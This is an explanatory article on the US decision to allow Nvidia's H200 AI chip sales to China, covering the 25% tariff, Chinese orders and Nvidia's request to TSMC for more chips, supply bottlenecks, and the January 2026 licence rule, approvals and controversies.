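# Nvidia's request to TSMC for more H200 chips to sell to China

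## The H200 and the US decision to allow its sale to China

The H200 is a processor for artificial intelligence. The American company Nvidia designs it, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it. US export rules barred its sale to China until December 2025, when President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could ship it to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25%. By the end of that month, news reports described large Chinese orders and a request from Nvidia to TSMC for more chips. In November 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

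### The chip and its maker

The H200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which suits it to both training AI models and running them afterwards (inference). Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC, a foundry that manufactures chips for other companies. TSMC prints the processor onto silicon wafers, then packages it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps the processor supplied with data. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, treats wafers, packaging and memory each as a possible bottleneck.

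The H200, released in 2024, is the best chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation. It has the same processor as the older H100 but more and faster memory. By December 2025, Nvidia's US customers were buying chips from the next generation, Blackwell, and the company expected to release the following generation, Rubin, in late 2026.

The H200 was a generation old but far from obsolete. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report for the Institute for Progress think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips. They estimated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster by using H200s and spending about 50% more. Their report is critical of exports, and the estimate assumes that laboratories train in an 8-bit number format, which leaves out Blackwell's faster 4-bit one. They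 also pointed out that TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell with the same 4-nanometre process and that the two compete for much of the same memory and packaging, so making more H200s can mean making fewer Blackwells when supply is short.

### Six times the H20, or thirteen

Nvidia designed the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip than the H200, for China to fit earlier US limits. Nvidia's specifications give the H200 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves on and off the chip, of 4.8 terabytes per second. *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, an article on the trade site TweakTown, lists 96 gigabytes and 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20. The two chips are fairly close on memory, but Nvidia cut the H20's computing power deeply.

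| | H200 | H20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 141 GB | 96 GB | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.2 |
| Peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity | 1,979 TFLOPS | 296 TFLOPS | 6.7 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 | 6.7 |

(One TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second.)

Published estimates of that cut differ by about a factor of two. TechInsights puts the H200 at 13 times the H20. Chris McGuire puts it at over six times in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, and Khan and colleagues put it at almost six.

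The figure of 13 comes from dividing the H200's 3,958 TFLOPS by the H20's 296, but only the H200 number assumes sparse data. Nvidia's chips can skip multiplications by zero when at least two values in every group of four are zero, which doubles their theoretical peak speed. A model without that pattern doesn't get this speedup.

We can check this using total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. TPP is a chip's speed without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The South China Morning Post, citing Bernstein Research, reported a TPP of 15,832 for the H200. Dividing by 8 bits gives a speed of 1,979, exactly half what Nvidia advertises. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) gives the H20 a TPP of about 2,400, which matches a speed of 296 at 8 bits after rounding. Without sparsity, the H200 is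 therefore about 6.7 times as fast as the H20, so "over six times" is right and "almost six" is slightly low.

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. McGuire explains that training depends heavily on computing power, while memory bandwidth often matters more for inference. Khan and colleagues accept that the H20 is highly competitive on price for some inference work. The H200 was therefore a much bigger improvement for a Chinese company that wanted to train new models than for one that mostly wanted to run them.

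### Export licences and the controls before December 2025

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to sell a listed product to a country covered by the controls must first apply to BIS, describing the goods, the customer and the intended use. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

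BIS reviews each licence application under its stated policy for that kind of product. It normally refuses applications if the policy is a presumption of denial, and judges each on its facts if the policy is case-by-case review. A licence lifts only the American prohibition, so a sale still requires a customer who wants the chips and whose government allows their import.

These rules apply even to chips that never enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how BIS expanded its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with US technology, to include advanced computing chips. Nvidia therefore needs the US government's permission to send such chips from Taiwan to China.

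The widening came in October 2022, together with the first broad controls on AI chips, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. For the next three years, Nvidia and BIS responded to each other's moves. Nvidia released the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. In October 2023, BIS rewrote its thresholds around total processing performance, which brought those chips under the controls too. Nvidia responded with the H20. Khan and colleagues put the H200 at almost ten times the threshold, so no small adjustment could have brought it within the rules.

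In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. By August it had changed course, and BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that some former US officials objected that the government was trading a national security decision for revenue, when it had previously rejected Chinese attempts to bargain over such controls.

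The Chinese government then obstructed sales. Its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over the H20's security, and in August Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the chip. In September the regulator effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

Observers disagreed about why China had refused the H20. McGuire thought the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since China was so short of computing power that any American chip would help, and holding out might win a better one. Khan and colleagues put more weight on industrial policy, and expected Beijing to keep restricting foreign chips to guarantee demand for domestic ones, whatever Washington did. Both motives could have played a part, but if the refusal was mainly a tactic, the offer of a much stronger chip ought to have ended it.

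### The announcement of 8 December 2025

Washington made that offer a few months later. In November 2025, Trump had decided not to let China have the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip. The H200 was a compromise of sorts. It is older than the B30A and has less computing power, though McGuire notes that its memory bandwidth is 20% higher.

Trump announced the decision on his social network, Truth Social. DW reported that he wrote that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that the United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries under conditions that protected national security. He added that Xi had "responded positively". Fortune (2025) confirmed that the approval did not include the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

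The post gave the government's share as "$25%". A White House official said this meant 25%, up from 15% in August, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Trump said the Commerce Department was finalizing the details and that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chip companies. He set no limit on the number of chips.

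His case for the policy was mostly economic. He said it would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and he blamed the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. McGuire thought Washington was also motivated by a worry that the Chinese company Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. He considered the worry misplaced because he estimated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

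The announcement left open who would pay the 25% and under what law. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) also pointed out that new sales might not follow, because Beijing had told companies not to use US technology.

### How the 25% fee became a tariff

The most direct way to collect the money would have been to charge Nvidia for each licence or tax each export, but both methods face obstacles in US law. The Export Clause of the Constitution (Article I, Section 9, Clause 5) forbids the federal government to tax exports, though it allows user fees. A statute, 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), forbids BIS to collect fees for considering or issuing export licences. The Congressional Research Service had identified both provisions in September 2025, when it examined the 15% arrangement for the H20. It did not call the 15% share unlawful, but said the provisions might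 be relevant, depending on facts that were still emerging.

In January 2026 the administration switched to collecting the money when the chips entered the United States, which required two measures, issued a day apart.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a shipment straight from there to China would not pass through US customs. On 13 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. One condition, in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), was that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. BIS said the testing was meant to verify the chips' performance and security, but it also brought them into the United States, where they could be charged a tariff.

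Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which imposed the tariff, on 14 January. The Federal Register published it as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It puts a 25% duty on certain advanced chips from 15 January, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

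The definition of those chips is very narrow. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), one of the definition's two bands covers chips with a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within this band, with a total processing performance of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800.

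Two further provisions make this import duty similar to a charge on foreign sales. The proclamation exempts chips for use in US data centres, research, startups, the public sector and various other domestic purposes, so the duty falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. It also rules out drawback, the refund that customs law ordinarily allows when an importer re-exports goods. With drawback, Nvidia could have reclaimed most of the duty once the chips left for China.

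If an H200 enters the United States with a customs value of $20,000 (a round number for illustration), the importer owes a tariff of $5,000. The Treasury keeps that money after the laboratory tests the chip and Nvidia ships it to its licensed customer in China. The tariff only approximates Trump's 25% of the sale, because the customs value may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. Mayer Brown notes that a company also owes the duty if it brings these chips into the United States before selling them to customers in other foreign countries. TechInsights thought supply was tight enough for Nvidia to raise its prices and pass the whole charge on to buyers.

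The design partly answers both legal objections. Customs officers collect the duty, so BIS charges nothing for a licence, and the duty is on its face a tax on imports. The Export Clause objection is harder to dismiss. A challenger could argue that the duty is in substance an export tax, because it applies to chips passing through the United States on their way abroad but not to chips that stay.

The administration's answer to such doubts must be inferred from the proclamation, which defends the duty purely as a measure on imports and mentions neither China nor the Export Clause. It cites the Commerce Secretary's finding that the United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that this dependence endangers national security. According to the proclamation, the duty will encourage companies to manufacture at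 home. That reasoning fits chips that American companies import to use, but it fits the China-bound H200s poorly, since they enter the United States only because BIS requires a laboratory there to test them.

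## December 2025: the Chinese orders and the request to TSMC

Chinese companies began asking Nvidia about buying H200s before Washington had decided how to collect its 25%. Reuters' *Alibaba, ByteDance Eager for H200 Chips* (2025) reported that TikTok's owner ByteDance and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba had done so within two days of Trump's announcement. Nvidia was making only very limited quantities of the chip because it had turned most of its capacity over to Blackwell and Rubin. Over the next three weeks, Reuters published three more stories about how Nvidia planned to meet the demand.

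### The three reports

On 12 December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had told Chinese clients it was considering adding H200 capacity because orders exceeded production, citing two people briefed on the matter. One of them thought Nvidia was leaning towards doing it. TSMC would not discuss its allocations to particular customers and referred Reuters to public remarks by its chief executive, C.C. Wei, about how it plans capacity, according to Reuters' updated story, *Nvidia May Boost H200 Production on Surging China Demand* (2025).

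Ten days later, two sources told Reuters that Nvidia aimed to ship 5,000 to 10,000 eight-chip modules, or 40,000 to 80,000 H200s, from stock before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February (*Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, carried by BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Another source said that Nvidia would also add production capacity and start taking orders for it in the second quarter of 2026. All of this depended on Beijing, which had not yet approved any purchases.

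On 31 December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had approached TSMC to increase production. The story drew on five people, and some of its claims had more support than others:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026 | Two sources |
| Nvidia had 700,000 in stock | Two sources |
| About 100,000 of those were GH200s, which join a Hopper GPU to Nvidia's own Grace central processor | One source |
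| Nvidia had asked TSMC to begin making more, with work expected to start in the second quarter | One source |
| The price would be around $27,000 per chip | "The sources", number not given |

No source gave the size of Nvidia's order to TSMC, and two said it was still unclear. Subtracting Nvidia's stock from the Chinese orders leaves a gap of at least 1.3 million chips, but Nvidia would need that many only if every order was real and it meant to fill them all. It could have asked TSMC for a small fraction of that number.

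Nvidia responded that it continuously manages its supply chain and that licensed sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States". It did not confirm or deny the orders, the stock or the request. TSMC declined to comment.

### What anonymous sources can establish

The accounts of five people close to private talks are decent evidence that the talks happened and of roughly what the parties told each other, but much weaker evidence for a total like 2 million. Two people who give the same figure may have got it from the same briefing, and Reuters did not say whether its sources worked for Nvidia, a buyer or someone else in the supply chain. Some of the possible sources also had a motive to make demand look high. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital Partners told Reuters that Chinese customers were placing large orders while lobbying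 their government to relax its restrictions.

At the CES trade show on 6 January, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed that the H200 was in mass production, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production for Chinese Market on Strong Demand* (2026). That was well before the second quarter, so either the source had the timing wrong or Nvidia had started with capacity it already held. Huang called demand "very high" but declined to give volumes or dates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H200 demand in China is 'very high'*. Nvidia had confirmed that it was making more chips, but not that it had the 2 million orders.

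On 8 January, two sources told Reuters that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance, with no right to cancel or get a refund, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. Five days later, Nvidia denied requiring upfront payment, in a statement carried by Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). It's hard to know whom to believe, but the answer affects how firm the orders for 2 million chips were. Orders that buyers had paid for and could not cancel would have been close to sales. If Nvidia's denial is right, buyers needed much less money to place a large order.

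### The price and the money at stake

Two million chips at $27,000 each would bring in $54 billion, and 25% of that is $13.5 billion. The chips in stock account for about $19 billion of the total. Two weeks earlier, TechInsights had made a similar estimate, putting Chinese demand at $40–50 billion if nothing constrained supply. The $27,000 price was approximate, and Reuters' sources said it would vary with the volume and the customer.

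They also gave prices for eight-chip modules in yuan, which work out as follows at the exchange rate of the day, about 7 yuan to the dollar:

| Eight-chip module | Price in yuan | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20, no longer available | 1.2 million | $21,400 |
| H200 from Nvidia | 1.5 million | $26,800 |
| H200 on the grey market | over 1.75 million | over $31,300 |

Reuters had found universities, data-centre firms and entities affiliated with China's military trying to buy H200s on the grey market, the trade in chips that reach China through unofficial channels. Nvidia's price was about 15% lower than the grey-market price.

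The H200 cost 25% more than the H20 but about 80% less per unit of computing power. It cost slightly more per unit of memory bandwidth, so it was a bargain for training but much less clearly so for inference.

### Who was ordering, and how many

Most of the orders came from China's big internet companies, two of the sources told Reuters. These companies train their own models, and domestic chips were weakest at training. People familiar with the companies' thinking said Chinese alternatives were better suited to inference. Chiou put the H200's computing performance at two to three times that of the best Chinese accelerator.

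More has been reported about ByteDance than about any other buyer. It bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, according to Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. The South China Morning Post reported that it planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from 85 billion, if H200 sales went ahead. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and The American Bazaar noted that the budget could change. ByteDance was also developing its own chip, intended to match the H20 at lower cost.

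ByteDance's Nvidia budget gives a rough check on the reported orders for 2 million chips. At 1.5 million yuan per module, 100 billion yuan buys about 67,000 modules, or 530,000 chips. So even if ByteDance had spent the entire budget on H200s, it would have accounted for only about a quarter of the orders, leaving nearly 1.5 million chips for other companies. That is possible, but it would be a large amount for companies that had each bought less than ByteDance the year before.

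Other reports point to smaller numbers. McNamee's *China tells tech firms to prepare Nvidia H200 orders* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they were interested in more than 200,000 chips, or more than 400,000 in total. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report in the Korean newspaper Hankyung of $3 billion in new Chinese orders since the previous month, which would pay for only about 110,000 H200s. Hankyung may have counted only firm contracts. The gap between $3 billion and $54 billion is so large that the two reports almost certainly used different definitions of an order.

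### Why an order is not a sale

The orders were customers' requests to Nvidia. They would become sales only if the US and Chinese governments both allowed them and Nvidia had the chips to deliver. Nvidia had already written down $5.5 billion of inventory in 2025 after the US government abruptly stopped sales of the H20.

The quantities were not settled either. On 23 January, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had only recently cleared Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to discuss specifics such as the amounts they would need (*China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*, carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Anything the three companies had told Nvidia in December must have been provisional.

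Scarcity also gives buyers a reason to exaggerate their orders. If Nvidia had divided its 700,000 chips in proportion to orders totalling 2 million, each customer would have received 35% of its request, so a company that needed 35,000 chips would have had to order 100,000. Once its rivals did the same, the percentage would fall and everyone would have reason to ask for more. Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming, and it works best when buyers can cancel with little penalty.

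There is no direct evidence that Chinese companies padded their December orders, though they had a motive, since they were already pressing Nvidia about supply. They may also have wanted to stockpile chips. Liu reported that ByteDance hoarded chips in 2025 because it feared Washington would cut off its supply. Companies that stockpile chips take delivery of them, so those orders would have become real sales, but earlier than the buyers needed the chips.

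### Wafers, packaging and memory

To make more H200s, Nvidia needed more wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives the most detailed public account of how these inputs overlap with those of other chips. IFP is the think tank that also published Khan and colleagues' critical report on exports.

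| Chip | Wafer process | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 4 nm | CoWoS-S | HBM3E, 8 layers |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4 nm, enhanced | CoWoS-L | HBM3E, 8 layers |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3 nm | CoWoS-L | HBM4 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3 nm | CoWoS-S | HBM3E, 8 layers |

The H200 competes most directly with Blackwell for wafers. TSMC can move a production line between the two chips' versions of its 4-nanometre process by changing settings such as temperature and pressure, without replacing the main tools. Rubin needs the newer 3-nanometre process, but the two processes share 85–90% of their tools, so TSMC can convert lines from one to the other, though not while they are making H200s. Wei said that TSMC was converting capacity from its 5-nanometre family, which includes the H200's process, to 3 nanometres "wherever necessary", according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing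 Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

The H200's packaging overlaps less with that of Nvidia's own newer chips. CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, is TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its memory on a shared layer of wiring called an interposer. The H200's interposer is a single piece of silicon, while Blackwell and Rubin use small silicon bridges set in an organic material, which takes partly different equipment. Google's TPU v7 uses the same type as the H200, so Google was the more direct competitor for packaging capacity. IFP also notes that Amkor, an American contractor, reportedly did most of the packaging of H200s for China, which would have reduced TSMC's workload.

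The H200 and the B200 use the same memory, HBM3E, with six stacks in each H200 and eight in each B200. (Hankyung reported eight for the H200 as well, but six 24-gigabyte stacks hold 144 gigabytes, close to the advertised 141, while eight would hold 192.) If memory makers can't produce more stacks, each H200 takes the memory of three-quarters of a B200. The 1.3 million H200s in the gap would need 7.8 million stacks, enough for 975,000 B200s. Because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, IFP estimates that each H200 made for China would displace B200s with about 1.7 times its computing power. IFP presents these figures as a maximum.

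All three inputs were scarce. In October 2025, Wei told investors that AI demand was stronger than TSMC had thought three months earlier (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). According to IFP, Wei said in November that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what TSMC could supply, and TSMC executives described packaging as sold out into 2026. The three big memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had also sold out their HBM for the year.

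Within weeks, Samsung and SK Hynix raised their HBM3E prices for 2026 by nearly 20%, according to a Korean press report in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025). Buyers had expected prices to fall. Demand for the H200 was only part of the reason for the increase. The Asia Business Daily's *HBM3E Prices Surge Ahead of HBM4 Generational Shift* also attributed it to orders from Google and Amazon, and ordinary memory had become so profitable that it was competing with HBM for the same factories.

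### Would other customers wait longer?

These shortages are why the 31 December story raised the prospect of tighter AI chip supplies worldwide. If TSMC and the memory makers were already at full capacity, making chips for China would displace other products. New factories could not add capacity in time. TSMC says it works with customers at least two to three years ahead, and the source expected work on the extra H200s to start within six months.

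Nvidia's assurance holds up fairly well for the chips it already had. According to IFP, its recorded sales of H100s and H200s outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. Nvidia also had 700,000 unsold H200s, which suggests that Americans were not waiting for them at the going price. Some might have wanted them at $27,000, since online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, though large buyers could reportedly pay under $20,000. IFP is critical of these exports, but it found only weak public evidence that selling the stock would take chips from US customers.

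New production is harder to reconcile with the assurance. Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's projected CoWoS output for 2026, and a customer that books capacity early can decide later which chips to make with it. Nvidia could therefore have started on H200s quickly, but it would have made fewer Blackwells or Rubins. If it had obtained extra capacity instead, TSMC's other customers, such as Google and AMD, would have had less, and many of their chips were also bound for American data centres.

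Thomas Howell, a trade attorney, disputes this in *Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argues that the H200 and Rubin have distinct supply chains, with different wafer processes, packaging and memory, so Nvidia can make both without a trade-off. These differences would slow any switch from one chip to the other. But TSMC was converting lines from the older process family to the newer one, and SK Hynix and Micron make the memory layers for HBM3E and HBM4 on the same processes. Howell also leaves out Blackwell, which shares the most with the H200 and which American customers were still waiting for.

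In December Nvidia promised only that its "ability to supply" customers in the United States would not be affected. It could keep that promise by delivering everything it had committed to, even if it might otherwise have delivered more. In January its finance chief, Colette Kress, extended the assurance to customers around the world, according to MEXC's *Nvidia reports strong China demand for H200* (2026), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's site. How much this mattered depended on the size of the order to TSMC, which Reuters' sources did not know.

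## The US licence rule, the approvals and the objections

Two weeks after Reuters reported the request to TSMC, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required companies exporting H200s to China to certify that making the chips would not take factory capacity away from users in the United States. The requirement, which took effect on 15 January 2026, was close to an assurance Nvidia had already given. Nvidia could easily certify this for chips in a warehouse, but much less easily for chips that TSMC had yet to make.

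### What the rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), opens case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. BIS gives AMD's MI325X as another example.

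The relaxed rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia shipped the same chip to China directly from Taiwan, or sold it to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still start from a presumption of denial.

An applicant must also supply nine certifications to get case-by-case review. They come down to this:

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
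|---|---|
| US supply | The exports will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users |
| Quantity | Exports of the chip to China and Macau will total at most half the computing power of the same chip shipped for US use |
| Military use | No military, intelligence or weapons user, and nobody on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations, will receive the chips or use them remotely |
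| Customer screening | The buyer describes its screening and physical security, and names any cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Trained models | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory will confirm the chips' specifications before export |

Much of this depends on what the buyer tells Nvidia. BIS said it would "routinely confirm" the relevant parts, using whatever methods it thought appropriate. The laboratory can confirm that a sample of the chips matches the application, but not who will end up using them. BIS also accepts a commitment to certify before export instead of the certification itself, so Nvidia may not have certified anything when BIS approves an application.

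### Four million chips at home to sell two million in China

BIS set the quantity limit in computing power, measured as TPP, but every H200 has the same TPP, so for a single product the limit works as a count of chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 2 million H200s, with a combined TPP of 31.7 billion. To export them all, Nvidia would have needed to ship twice as many, 4 million, to customers in the United States between the product's first commercial shipment in the country and the date of the licence application. H100s don't appear to count, although they use the same processor, because BIS also defines the product by its memory.

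Nvidia had almost certainly not shipped that many. The Institute for Progress's figures show its combined H100 and H200 sales outside China falling from 791,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. If sales fell in a straight line between those two figures, they totalled about 2.4 million chips over the six quarters.

The limit also had little room to grow. Even if all 23,000 chips in that last quarter had been H200s for the United States, they would have raised the Chinese allowance by only 11,500. Selling China the 700,000 chips reportedly in stock would have required 1.4 million shipments to the United States, which is at least conceivable.

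### Why new production was harder to license

The supply certification covers all of Nvidia's advanced chips, not just the H200. If exports to China delayed an American order for Blackwells, Nvidia could not fill the Chinese order. The certification therefore depends on the supply of memory as well as wafers. Representative John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House China committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the shortage of memory chips was an "immediate challenge" under the new conditions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). He expected the shortage to limit the number of licences.

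Nvidia must certify that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for anyone in the United States, not just Nvidia's own customers. That includes capacity TSMC would have used for Google or AMD chips bound for American data centres. Because TSMC was short of capacity, this was difficult to promise for a large new order.

The rule allows for "normal lead times", and Nvidia could have argued that a long wait may be normal in a shortage. It could also have argued that the capacity would otherwise have gone to customers outside the United States. BIS did not explain how it would check a claim about what a factory would have made instead.

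### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, so for most of 2026 the public learned about approvals bit by bit. BIS had issued Nvidia's first H200 licence by mid-March, when Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks had read it. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE was among the latest Chinese companies to receive approval.

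On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published fuller licence records under a law that allows disclosure in the national interest. According to the records, as of 11 May companies had asked to send about 3.44 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications. All 21 were marked "approved, not shipped".

Nvidia accounted for 579,868 of the approved chips and AMD for the other 300,000. Nvidia's share was smaller than its reported December stock of 700,000, which included 100,000 GH200s, and slightly smaller than the stock without them. Five months after the request to TSMC, BIS had not approved enough chips to require Nvidia to make any new H200s.

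Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the approvals for four well-known companies:

| Recipient | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | about 608,000 |

Alibaba's figure matches the licence limit that Quartz (2026) described, 75,000 chips per approved company. Tencent's is exactly double that limit, perhaps because two Tencent companies qualified separately.

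All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the department added some recipients only after BIS had cleared their licences. The list is separate from BIS's Entity List and the January rule doesn't mention it, so a listed company can still get a licence unless BIS finds that it is a military user under BIS's own definition.

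McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that companies on the list had received over 30% of the chips sent to China, and he doubted that Commerce had done a serious national security review. The four companies were approved for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total approved, but the records don't show that any chips had been sent.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". A BIS spokesperson said that several government agencies consult on each decision. BIS staff reportedly came under pressure to speed up approvals, which would be consistent with either a slow process or a careless one.

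Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought BIS had shown some restraint by approving only about one in four of the chips requested. The low approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because applicants may have inflated their requests for the same reasons buyers had for inflating their orders, and a fixed maximum per company cuts large requests without anyone judging the buyer. According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the stated user) as "low".

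### The empty offices

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) also accused Nvidia of asking to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to get chips to Chinese customers. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, and called both fake.

The New York Times had already visited the addresses of New Matrix and Maginfra. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, describes New Matrix as a 17-month-old company with approval to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed office in Beijing was empty, and the building's managers had no record of it. Chinese corporate records connected two of its main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024. Maginfra's office also appeared unused, and analysts linked the company to Inspur,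 a server maker on the same list.

Neither company replied to reporters. BIS told the Times that it reviews every application carefully for national security risks. It also said it had imposed $324 million in export penalties in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Nvidia said its limited H200 shipments were legal and that BIS had authorized them. In these replies, neither BIS nor Nvidia explained who was behind the two companies. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that Commerce or Nvidia was checking enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

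The rule excludes any sale in which a party is on the Entity List, so BIS needed to know who owned these companies before it could apply its conditions. If reporters could find the connections in corporate records, BIS and Nvidia could have found them too. An empty registered office doesn't prove smuggling, however, because a young company may do its assembly somewhere else.

### Would China's military use the chips?

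Warren said that the sales risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance", the South China Morning Post reported. In a letter that Rep. Amo's office published, lawmakers pointed out that, hours before Trump announced the sales, the Justice Department had described keeping H200s and similar chips from China as a national security necessity. They added that the 25% fee gave the government a reason to approve more sales.

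Rizzo replied that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". It may well be unwise for an army to depend on a supplier that a rival government can cut off, but some institutions with military connections have tried to get Nvidia chips. Reuters had found entities affiliated with China's military seeking H200s on the grey market, and Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported purchases by universities that Washington had blacklisted. These cases concern unlicensed channels and are better evidence of demand than of how the chips were later used, but they make it hard to accept that military users would not want the chips.

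Even with perfect screening, a ban on military users also can't stop the army from benefiting indirectly from the chips. A commercial laboratory could legally train a model on licensed H200s, and the army could later use that model or something derived from it. BIS's restrictions on sharing trained models address part of this problem, but enforcing them would mean tracking files inside China.

### Would the sales shrink the US lead?

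David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, made the administration's main strategic argument, that access to American chips would discourage Chinese companies such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia and AMD. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued more broadly in the bureau's announcement of the rule that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

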